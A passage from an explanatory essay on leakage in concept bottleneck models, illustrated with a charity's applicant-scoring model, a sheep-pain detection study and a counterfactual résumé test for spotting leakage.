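where $C_i$ is the true value of the concept, $\hat C_i$ is the network's score for it, and $Y$ is the outcome. The function $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. For the charity, the writing score would leak if it revealed more about the right hiring decision than the true quality of the writing does.

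*When Do Language-Grounded Explanations Help?* (2026) describes a system that looks for signs of pain in sheep's faces. The system labelled six of eleven noses as an "extended V", although people had labelled all six a "shallow U". Each wrong label counted towards a verdict of no pain. The system had learned some visual cue that goes with pain-free sheep, and its explanation presented that cue as the shape of the nose.

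Checking a network's accuracy doesn't reveal errors in its concept scores. Debole and colleagues found that networks could often predict correctly from poor scores. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) notes that even networks that use random words as concepts do much better than chance.

Developers train these networks to predict the outcome, which encourages leakage. Nobody has trained the charity's model to make its writing score predict who gets an interview, so that cause of leakage is absent, but the halo effect can produce much the same result. If all three scores mostly reflect an overall impression, the decision will appear to depend on experience, writing and fit when it mostly depends on that impression.

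Yes-or-no factors, like those in IDEA, allow less leakage than graded scores. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines leakage as the information about the outcome that graded scores contain and yes-or-no values lack. But a model can still answer yes for the wrong reason.

To look for leakage, the charity could add a famous university to Dana's résumé, change nothing else and have the model score her again. If her writing score rises from 5 to 6, her total rises from 6.9 to 7.2 and she gets an interview. The charity can then see which score the university affected and how much that changed her total, which it couldn't learn from a change in a direct ranking.
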